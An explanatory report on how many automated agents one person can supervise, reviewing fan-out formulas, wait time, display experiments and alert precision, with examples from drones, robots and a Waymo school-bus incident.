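# Can better interfaces, alerts and workflows raise the number of automated agents one person can supervise?

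## What limits the number of agents one person can supervise?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated machines, monitors their progress and intervenes when something goes wrong, but does not operate them by hand. Armed forces use it for drones, warehouses for robots and taxi companies for driverless cars, and programmers now use it for AI programs that work through a task by themselves. Such a system is an agent if it pursues its task over time with some independence. One person can supervise several agents if each needs attention only now and then. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study from Coventry University, reports that after two decades of research, estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise still range from two to 12. It attributes much of the spread to experiments that did not separate watching the vehicles from dealing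 with their problems.

An incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates the supervisor's role. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

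The exchange got the work done, since a stationary car received an answer and continued its trip. But the assistant was also there to prevent mistakes and did not stop this one. Because a supervisor can do well at completing work and badly at detecting faults, the practical limit on supervision is the largest number of agents at which both stay above a stated standard.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. The assistants answer questions from the cars rather than watching them, and the driving software can reject their answers. The Austin case does not prove that 43 is too many, because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause and a wrong answer can come from a poor video image or a misread question as easily as from overload. Regulatory trouble has continued, with the US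 road-safety regulator opening a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### The capacity formula

The usual way to estimate capacity counts only completed work. It is based on neglect tolerance, which *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines as a pair of times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore an agent before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to understand the agent's problem, solve it and instruct the agent. Together, these times determine fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working effectively at once.

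Suppose that each robot can run alone for as long as three interactions take. The supervisor instructs the first robot, leaves it, and has time for three more before the first one needs help again. That makes four robots: the three that fit into the neglect time, and the first. With a fifth, the round takes too long and the first robot drops below standard before the supervisor gets back to it. In general:

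fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent with 10 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time gives a fan-out of 11.

Neglect time and interaction time both depend on the performance standard chosen. Lowering the standard lengthens neglect time, because the agent takes longer to fall below it, but may also lengthen interaction time, because the agent then has further to recover. Both also depend on the surroundings, so a robot that can cross an empty hall alone may need help every few seconds in a cluttered one. A fan-out figure therefore applies to a particular combination of agent, interface, task and standard, not to the agent alone.

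Neglect time roughly reflects the agent's ability, and interaction time the quality of the interface, but the division isn't exact. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the hypothetical example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the supervisor would be worse off.

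Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real fleet. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, staff asked seven companies in early 2026 how often remote workers assist their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Without knowing how often Waymo's cars get help, outsiders can't calculate their neglect time or judge how close 43 vehicles per assistant is to the limit.

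### Why Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time

Neglect time is also hard to measure in the laboratory. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) at first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they took to arrive or get stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone.

Videotapes of the sessions suggested some of the reasons. People saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got there. They also distrusted the robot's handling of small obstacles, and set it short goals they were sure it could reach. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's working time overlapped with the time a person spent attending to it. A driver who watches a moving robot because its distance meter is unreliable isn't neglecting it, even though the robot is working on its own.

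They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two versions differ by at most one agent. Olsen and Wood set activity time equal to neglect time plus the part of interaction time during which the agent keeps working. If the agent works through the whole interaction, their formula gives the same result as the first one. If it stands still throughout, the result is lower by one. A car is close to the first case because it moves almost all the time the driver is steering. The driver can hardly look away, so activity time barely exceeds interaction time and fan-out is about one. A factory robot is closer to the second case, since it stands idle during a day of setup and then runs for days or months.

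Activity time has the advantage of recording what people do, including what they do out of distrust. But this means it depends on the person as well as the agent. A display that made people trust a robot more would lengthen its activity time even if the robot had not changed.

### What fills the interaction time

Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four components:

1. Choosing an agent: reviewing the state of all of them and deciding which one needs attention next.
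2. Switching context: recovering the goals and problems of that agent.
3. Solving the problem: working out what the agent should do.
4. Giving the command.

Ordinary desktop software involves mostly the last two. Olsen and Wood found that giving the command was a minor part of the work with several robots, so a faster way to enter commands saves little there.

The first two components also grow with the number of agents, because there are more agents to compare and more situations to keep apart. Interaction time therefore affects fan-out and is partly affected by it, so someone who measures 1 minute with three agents shouldn't expect 1 minute with eleven. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz estimated both the time to grasp a vehicle's situation and the time to intervene, before judging whether one operator could handle several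 vehicles.

### Waiting

Both formulas assume that the supervisor turns to an agent the moment it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) drops that assumption and adds wait time, the time an agent spends needing attention but not getting it.

Some of this time comes from queues. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need a new route at once, the second waits until the supervisor has finished with the first. The rest comes from problems the supervisor hasn't noticed because they have lost situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. This happens when too many things compete for the supervisor's attention, but also when the supervisor has too little to do and grows bored or complacent. An agent can therefore wait for minutes even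 when the supervisor is free to help it.

The effect of a delayed response depends on the agent. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, told Markey's office that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request for assistance goes unanswered. By that account, the delay makes the delivery later but does not compromise safety. A drone losing its bearings over hostile ground has no similarly safe way to wait for help.

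Cummings and Mitchell put wait time into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

In the example, 1.5 minutes of waiting cuts the fan-out from 11 to 5. A drop of that size is plausible, since waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent in Cummings and Mitchell's small drone simulation. Most of that loss came from problems that went unnoticed.

Cummings and Mitchell count the time a vehicle spends waiting as time when the supervisor should already have been interacting with it, because their aim is to keep every vehicle at an acceptable standard. If the aim were simply to keep the supervisor busy, long waits would make room for more agents, each idle for longer, since a waiting agent takes up none of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell offer their result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person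 will manage.

### Which quantity each design measure changes

Designers can work on three quantities in the corrected formula: interaction time, wait time and neglect time. Starting from the fan-out of 5, halving interaction time to 30 seconds raises it to 6. Halving wait time to 45 seconds raises it to 6.7, which in practice means six agents with some slack. Reducing wait time helps more here only because it is the longer of the two. Even with no interaction time, the fan-out would stay below 8 if the 1.5 minutes of waiting remained. Doubling neglect time, which usually takes a more capable agent, raises the fan-out to 9. Achieving the same gain through the interface would require halving both interaction time and wait time.

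| Design measure | Quantity it should change | How it might work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of all agents | Interaction time; waits for unnoticed problems | Shows each agent's state and recent history, so the supervisor has less to remember | Every added agent makes more to scan |
| Alert | Waits for unnoticed problems | Points to the agent in trouble | A poor measure of trouble draws attention to the wrong agent |
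| Schedule for the supervisor's attention | Waits in queues; time spent choosing an agent | Puts the most urgent agent first | The supervisor may not know why this agent came up, and needs longer to catch up |
| Explanation of an agent's conduct or plan | Time spent switching context and solving the problem | Replaces some of the supervisor's own diagnosis | Reading takes time, and a wrong plan distracts |
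| Staged approval, under which an agent takes some steps alone and needs consent for others | Neglect time | Minor steps no longer interrupt anyone | A step that needs consent can wait in a queue, and a harmful one may pass as minor |

Several of these measures can improve one quantity at the expense of another. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a guard who watches security cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard doesn't have to choose between them, but a fast intruder can slip past between views. If it shows the camera with the most movement, it will show waving trees on a windy night. A system that ranks robots by lack of progress has the same problem. It keeps returning a robot with a broken wheel to the top of the list, even though the best course may be to abandon that robot.

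### Assumptions and omissions

The formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues instead test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to attend to the others. They call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The robots in their own three-robot experiment were not independent, because any robot could collect any goal. In the most complex mazes, people who had only simple controls stationed the robots in different zones, ignored those with nothing nearby, and finished much sooner than predicted. Dependence between agents can therefore help a supervisor, though it could also hinder one if agents spoil each other's work.

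Calculations based on average times can overstate how many agents one person can supervise. Eleven agents that each need 1 minute of attention in every 11 take up all of the supervisor's time, leaving none spare when three of them fail together. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance declined markedly when utilisation, the share of working time the supervisor spends busy with a task, rose above about 70 percent. In the example, eight agents already exceed that level, before any allowance for waiting. Wait time also increases with the number of agents because queues grow, so a wait time measured with five agents is a poor guide to the wait with ten.

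Sometimes the task limits the number of useful agents before the supervisor's capacity does. If there are only two targets to reach, two robots are enough, and a third adds nothing, however easy it is to supervise.

The formula also fits continuous monitoring poorly. TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor* reported that 24 people in the Coventry experiment watched between three and nine simulated vehicles without having to solve the vehicles' problems, and that the researchers concluded five was a workable number. Waymo's figure of 43 is for a different job, in which nobody watches the cars and each car has to detect when it needs help.

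The most serious omission is fault detection. Neglect time ends when performance falls below the acceptable level, so measuring it depends on measuring performance correctly. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be doing well because it is closing in on its target at speed, although it is heading into a dead end. Such an agent doesn't request help or join a queue, so the time it spends going wrong can be counted as neglect time, which raises the computed fan-out. A supervisor who answers without looking closely also raises it, by shortening the interaction. In Austin, a hasty "No" would have raised the computed fan-out, while a slow, correct "Yes" would have lowered it. Measuring whether a supervisor catches faults requires counting the faults that occurred and the share that the supervisor stopped.

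## How much do better displays add, compared with better automation?

Olsen and Wood tested better displays and better robots separately in a series of simulated search races. Better robots multiplied fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, by about 3.5, while a better display raised it by 19 to 30 percent.

### Search races with three kinds of robot

In each race, eight people sat in one room at identical workstations and competed for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, to search a maze for ten hidden targets. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at once. Some paid volunteers had made little effort in earlier sessions, and fan-out was much higher once people were racing for prizes.

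People steered each robot by dragging a marker to the place it should go. The controls stayed the same, but the robots handled obstacles differently. A simple robot drove straight at its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A bouncing robot deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. A planning robot sensed the obstacles around it and worked out the shortest way past them.

For another competition, Olsen and Wood cut the screen resolution from 1600 by 1200 to 800 by 600, so the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll. In a separate competition, they kept the large display and reduced the obstacle density from 35 to 22 percent. The table gives the fan-out in each case.

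| Robot | Whole maze on screen | Maze needs scrolling | Gain from the larger display | Whole maze on screen, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 30% | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.47 | 19% | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 3.97 | 29% | 9.09 |

Planning robots raised the number of robots one person could supervise by about the same proportion on both displays. Because the two effects multiply, the larger display added only a third of a robot to that number with simple robots, but more than one with planning robots.

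The comparison depends on how large each change was, and there is no common scale for that. Going from a robot that stops at every obstacle to one that plans its route is a big improvement. The display comparison is between an adequate screen and one too small for the job, so it measures how much a bad display lowers fan-out. Replacing an adequate display with a very good one might add more or less than that. Fan-out for the planning robots also rose by 78 percent when there were fewer obstacles, far more than it rose with the larger display.

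Olsen and Wood had planned to test another display, which showed the whole maze from the start instead of revealing it as robots explored. They found that this changed the task, because people who could see the targets didn't have to survey the maze. They only had to find routes to the targets, which took fewer robots. Olsen and Wood therefore used hidden mazes in all the races.

They also report that scrolling raised "interaction effort", their measure of how much work a robot requires, by 25 to 46 percent. This is not independent evidence, because they calculated effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. They could not time interaction directly, since it happens largely in the person's head. If fan-out falls and activity time doesn't, effort rises automatically. By these definitions, interaction effort is the average interval between commands, so the increase means that people gave commands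 less often when they had to scroll.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work done. In a test of robot speed, slowing the bouncing robots from speed 15 to speed 3 raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. But the larger, slower team covered little more than half as much ground in the same time, based on the number of moving robots multiplied by their speed. The races also didn't measure fault detection, since the simulated robots never crashed or broke down.

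### The ceiling on faster interaction

A better display can shorten an interaction only by the time that people spend on things the display helps with. An overview of all the agents mainly helps the supervisor choose which one to attend to and recall what it was doing. Suppose that choosing and switching take up 40 percent of interaction time, and that a perfect display removes all of it. The other 60 percent remains, so fan-out rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 - 0.4), or 1.67. In general:

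largest gain = 1 / (1 - share of interaction time removed)

This assumes that agents run unattended for as long as before and that none of them has to wait. Waiting lowers the gain. In the earlier example with 1.5 minutes of waiting, cutting interaction time by 40 percent raises fan-out from 5 to only 5.8 if the wait stays the same.

The 40 percent is hypothetical, and an estimate based on measured times is much lower. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to retrieve objects from a maze. A label beside each robot's button showed whether the robot had finished its task, found an object or needed to leave the maze. Choosing the next robot took about 1.7 seconds of each 16-to-18-second interaction. Eliminating that time would raise fan-out by about 12 percent at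 most.

The 1.7 seconds don't include the time people needed to recall a robot's situation after choosing it, so a display that helped with both choosing and recalling could save more. The status labels may have already made choosing quick, but Crandall and Cummings did not test the system without them. Choosing took about as long with eight robots as with two, although Olsen and Wood had expected it to take longer with larger teams.

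Identifying objects mattered more. To pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. People who found the cities faster tended to score higher. Crandall and Cummings therefore suggest helping with identification, for instance with automatic target recognition. That would save more time than a better overview, but it is closer to better automation than to a better display.

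The number of objects retrieved levelled off at six robots. Robots still in the maze when time ran out counted as lost, and their number kept rising with team size. With eight robots, each one spent about half its time waiting for the person. The formula's limit on the gain from faster interaction doesn't include that waiting, so a display that helped people notice idle robots sooner could add more than that limit.

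### A timeline, with and without advice

Cummings and Mitchell tested whether better decision support reduces waiting. Each of their 12 participants supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the supervisor changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Nine participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones.

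Three people used each of four versions of the schedule:

- **Table:** arrival times, deadlines and the next expected action, as text.
- **Timeline:** the same information as coloured bars, one row for each drone.
- **Timeline with recommendations:** the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need the supervisor at once, and suggested delaying a target to spread the work.
- **Timeline with automatic action:** the software armed and fired the weapons unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds. With the other versions, the supervisor had to give these commands. Letting an agent act unless someone objects in time is called management by exception.

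After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the supervisor worked on their problem, 35.0 seconds in a queue behind other drones, and 263.7 seconds because the supervisor hadn't noticed the problem. This last kind of delay made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

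People who had recommendations or automatic action dealt with problems faster than those who had the table or the plain timeline. Only the table and the plain timeline differ purely in display, because the timeline presents the table's contents in a form that is easier to read. There was no statistically detectable difference in speed between those two groups, but with three people in each, only a very large difference would have shown up.

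The version of the schedule had no statistically significant overall effect on unnoticed problems. If the versions were equivalent, differences this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. But this is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because waits for unnoticed problems varied so much (the standard deviation was 239.7 seconds) that one inattentive person could shift the average of a group of three. Cummings and Mitchell found one significant difference between versions for these waits, which were shorter with automatic action than with recommendations in the harder session. That result calls for the same caution. The effect of having more events is much better supported, since every participant did both sessions and could be compared with themselves.

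The version with recommendations shortened individual interactions but unexpectedly made supervision worse overall. When its users had nothing urgent to do, they fixated on removing the busy periods the software predicted. Each suggestion fixed one conflict and sometimes created another, so there was usually more to improve. Meanwhile, they overlooked drones that needed help, and long queues built up late in the harder session. Their drones spent as much time in queues as those of people using the plain table.

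*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a longer account of what appears to be the same experiment. Recommendations led to the worst performance of the four versions. Automatic action did best on several measures, but its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. It therefore looks like the best version for completing work, but a dangerous one for catching errors.

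Waiting reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent. This range does not measure the difference between a good display and a bad one. Even automatic action, which had the smallest reduction, lost 36 percent of its theoretical capacity.

The corrected formula can also underestimate capacity. The times Crandall and Cummings measured give a predicted capacity of fewer than two robots, but their teams did best with four to six. A robot that waits part of the time still retrieves some objects, so adding it can raise the team's total even though it falls short of the standard set for each robot.

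### Newer displays in three dimensions

Several recent systems replace flat screens with a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room. *HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) tested one with 20 people, who each searched a corridor of offices and laboratories for five markers using two real wheeled robots. Half had a miniature map showing both robots. They could set destinations on it and let the robots drive themselves there, or take over with joysticks in tight places. The other half drove by joystick from a camera picture, switching between the robots.

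The group with the map finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, 23 percent less time than the joystick group's 11 minutes 17 seconds. People with the map tended to send the robots to different areas, while people in the joystick group often drove one robot at a time. But only the map group had robots that could navigate by themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the map from that of the automation. The map group also had 18 minutes of training, compared with 7 for the joystick group. And since everyone had two robots, the results don't show whether the map would let one person supervise more.

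Participants rated the map system 82.3 out of 100 for usability and the joystick system 68.5, but the two groups reported almost the same overall workload. Adekoya and colleagues also report significantly less frustration with the map, but the averages and standard deviations they give don't support a significant difference.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) kept the display the same and varied the size of the fleet. In seven-minute sessions, six experienced drone pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. Their headset showed a three-dimensional model of the site with the drones and their routes, along with a flat map and a list of each drone's status. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots about the state of the mission and the drones.

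| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of mission progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload as rated by the pilot, from 1 to 10 | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

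When pilots supervised 10 drones instead of 5, each drone covered about as many inspection points, but the pilots' scores on questions testing their awareness of drone status fell by about a quarter. The questions covered lost satellite positioning, near-collisions and other reasons why a drone had stopped. Ten drones look almost as manageable as five if only inspection points are counted, but the awareness scores suggest that pilots with ten would be slower to realise that one was in trouble. Xu and colleagues did not count missed faults directly.

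The drop in work per drone at 15 drones is harder to interpret because the site had only 532 inspection points. If each point counts once, 15 drones could cover an average of at most 35.5 each, which is fewer than each drone covered in the fleet of five. Some of the drop would therefore have occurred however well the pilots supervised.

Xu and colleagues also estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from the timings of their trial sessions. They treat it as an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 drones the practical range. In those sessions, pilots needed 38 seconds to take over a drone and fix its problem, and about 5 of those seconds went to understanding the situation. If a display removed those 5 seconds, pilots could handle at most 15 percent more problems of this kind in the same time.

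As with the drone schedule, early versions of the model helped pilots with one problem but drew their attention away from others. The model automatically turned, zoomed in and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. This made it quicker to take control of that drone, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission. The final version zooms in more gently.

None of the pilots did the same task with an ordinary screen, so the study can't show how much the three-dimensional model adds. The pilots rated the model's usefulness at 5.33 out of 7 and their intention to use it at 6, but most of the professionals thought five drones was a realistic number for real flights. One of them said he would be comfortable with five, that ten would be "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

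## Do filtered and ranked alerts let one person watch more agents?

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the drones' waiting time came from problems the supervisor hadn't noticed. Software that watches the agents and sounds an alert when one goes wrong is meant to prevent this. The supervisor then doesn't have to scan every agent and could in principle take on more. How many more depends on how long it takes to check the alerts, most of which may be false, and on how many faults trigger no alert.

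### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Behind every alert is a detector, which classifies each action of an agent as faulty or correct. An alert for a real fault is a hit, and an alert for a correct action is a false alarm. A fault that sets off no alert is a miss. Engineers describe a detector by its hit rate, the share of faults that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct actions that do. For the supervisor, the more useful number is alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem:

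alert precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose that 20 agents take 600 actions an hour, of which 0.5 percent, or three, are faulty. A detector that catches 90 percent of faulty actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct ones would produce an average of 2.7 real alerts and about 30 false ones an hour. Only about 8 percent of the alerts would be real, and checking them all at two minutes each would take the supervisor about 65 minutes for every hour the agents work.

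A designer can reduce false alarms by setting the detector to require stronger evidence before it raises an alert, but it will then miss more faults. With a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the strict detector raises about eight alerts an hour, 29 percent of them correct, and checking them takes 17 minutes. It misses 0.6 faults an hour, twice as many as the sensitive detector.

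Even so, a supervisor may catch more faults with the strict detector. Suppose they can spend 42 minutes an hour on alerts, or 70 percent utilisation, the level above which performance tends to decline. That is enough time to check 21 of the sensitive detector's 33 alerts. If the supervisor picks those at random and recognises every real fault among them, they catch 58 percent of all faults. With the strict detector, they can check every alert and catch 80 percent.

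In 42 minutes, one person could check every alert from 50 agents with the strict detector, but from only 12 with the sensitive one. This fourfold gain is much larger than the 19 to 30 percent that Olsen and Wood got from a larger display. But undetected faults rise even faster, from 0.18 an hour with 12 agents to 1.5 an hour with 50. The strict detector also would not meet a standard of catching 85 percent of faults, however many agents there were.

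Alert precision falls as agents become more capable. If the 20 agents made a tenth as many faults, the strict detector would still produce about six alerts an hour, because most of its alerts come from correct actions. The supervisor's work on alerts would fall by only a quarter, and precision would drop from 29 to 4 percent.

Some hospital alarms are about as imprecise as the sensitive detector. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites an intensive care study that counted 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Precision was 36.2 percent across all devices and 7.6 percent for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one in eleven warnings about risky drug combinations justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

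Such conditions can produce alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false or unimportant alerts. All 14 participants in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and lung intensive care unit, raised the problem. One estimated that 85 percent of alarms were false but added, "You are obligated by ethics to check every one of them."

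### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

People can depend on a detector in two ways. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when there is an alert, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. Reliance is what lets supervisors watch more agents, because they can leave alone the agents that haven't triggered an alert.

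In theory, frequent false alarms should reduce only a person's trust in the alerts, and frequent missed faults should reduce only their trust that silence means nothing is wrong.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read, so that checking it took mental effort. The reading left the safe range in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials.

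One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded falsely in 32 trials. The last group's never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. The table gives their average time to report a failure and a score for how well they told failures from normal readings, where zero means guessing.

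| Alarm | Response time, all failures | Response time when the alarm correctly sounded | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They still reported 93 percent of the failures for which the alarm sounded, but seem to have checked the gauge first. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect alarm.

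False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. In the group with many false alarms, silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Yet even while the alarm was silent, these students steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss, and so damages trust in the whole system.

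False alarms could therefore take up a supervisor's time both in checking the alerts and in checking agents that have raised none. The size of the effect in a real fleet is harder to predict. Because half of the trials contained a failure, even the alarm that often went off falsely had a precision of 56 percent, far higher than either detector in the example. Misses were also so common that students kept watching the gauge, and they caught 95 percent of the failures that the alarm missed. A supervisor whose detector misses one fault every few hours has much less reason to keep looking.

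The experiment measured both responses to alerts and missed faults, but each student had only one gauge to watch. Dixon and colleagues mention similar effects in an experiment by Levinthal and Wickens, one of the few alert studies to vary the number of agents. It compared people supervising two simulated drones with people supervising four.

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm may also depend on the person. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, participants acted as tank gunners while also operating a robot. A vibrating belt, paired in some conditions with a visual display, pointed them towards hostile targets. People who considered themselves good at controlling their attention did worse when there were many false alarms, because they stopped following the cues. People who considered themselves poor at it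 did worse when the cues missed targets, because they followed the cues and didn't look for anything else. The two groups reported similar levels of trust in the cues, so asking supervisors how much they trust their alerts may not reveal how they use those alerts.

Another experiment in the Army study used cues that were always correct. They helped the gunners detect hostile targets and drive the robot by remote control. But the cues didn't cover neutral targets, and the share of neutral targets the gunners found fell from 45 to 28 percent. A detector for known kinds of fault could likewise let a supervisor run more agents but make the supervisor worse at noticing other kinds.

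In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people made a similar trade deliberately. Participants looked for threats in images with the help of an imperfect alarm while doing a tracking task. As they gained experience, they accepted lower accuracy in finding threats to give more attention to tracking. A supervisor with a backlog has the same incentive to accept the detector's output without checking it.

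### How reliable does a detector have to be?

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help is about 70 percent, from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments. As quoted in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, they called 0.70 the "crossover point" below which an unreliable aid was worse than none.

This threshold is of little use for rare faults if reliability means the share of all judgements that are correct. By that measure, the sensitive detector in the example is 95 percent reliable, although 92 percent of its alerts are false. A detector that never sounded would be 99.5 percent reliable and catch nothing. A single figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed faults. The two imperfect alarms that Dixon and colleagues tested were both right in 60 percent of trials, but only the one with many false alarms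 was clearly worse than having no alarm.

Schuler instead combined earlier studies by analysing alerts and silence separately. Compliance rose with alert precision, and reliance rose with the share of silent periods in which nothing was wrong. People also checked the detector's judgement against other information more often when the detector was worse. Designers should therefore watch both figures instead of one. When faults are rare, silence is usually correct even with a poor detector, so low precision is more likely to cause trouble.

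High reliability also doesn't guarantee a large benefit. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that was fairly accurate and indicated how certain it was. They gave the aid too little weight, and their performance was close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining two judgements. People working in pairs combined their judgements much more efficiently. Calculations like those above are therefore optimistic, because they assume that people make full use of every alert.

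### Ranking by likelihood

Filtering removes weak alerts, while ranking keeps them but puts the strongest first. Suppose the two detectors in the example are one detector with two thresholds. The eight alerts an hour that pass the strict threshold form the top tier. The remaining 24 form a lower tier, which contains only 0.3 real faults an hour. The supervisor spends about 7 minutes checking alerts for each fault found in the top tier, and about 160 minutes for each one found in the lower tier.

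| Arrangement for 20 agents | Alerts per hour | Minutes spent checking, out of 42 available | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts, in random order | 33 | 42 | 58% |
| Top tier only | 8 | 17 | 80% |
| Top tier first, then lower tier | 33 | 42 | 85% |

Ranking catches the most faults, but checking the lower-tier alerts takes 25 minutes an hour and adds five percentage points to the share caught. A supervisor who wants to watch more agents would do better to spend that time on the top-tier alerts of another 30 agents. The lower tier is worth checking if the priority is to miss as few faults as possible among the existing 20. The calculation assumes that people keep taking lower-tier alerts seriously, which is doubtful when 99 percent of them are false.

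In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that indicate how likely a problem is. People did a tracking task while also deciding whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can improve how people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their mental load. The experiment measured performance on only two tasks, so it supports ranking alerts but doesn't show how many more agents a person could watch as a result.

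Telling people how reliable an alarm is overall may help less. In Schuler's experiments, people who had this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who learned from feedback after each trial. But a supervisor of real agents may not find out for days whether an alert was right, so might benefit more from being told the alarm's reliability.

### Ranking by severity

Alerts can also be ranked by how much harm the problem would do. The largest comparison is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which analysed 71,350 alerts warning doctors about dangerous drug combinations at two academic medical centres. Both centres used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

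Doctors accepted 29 percent of alerts at the centre with tiers and 10 percent at the other. They accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the tiered centre and 34 percent at the other. But the tiered system used hard stops for these alerts, which block the order, so the 100 percent acceptance is weak evidence that doctors paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for tiers themselves, and doctors accepted 29 percent of those at the tiered centre and 10 percent at the other. Even for these alerts, the two centres may have differed in ways unrelated to the display.

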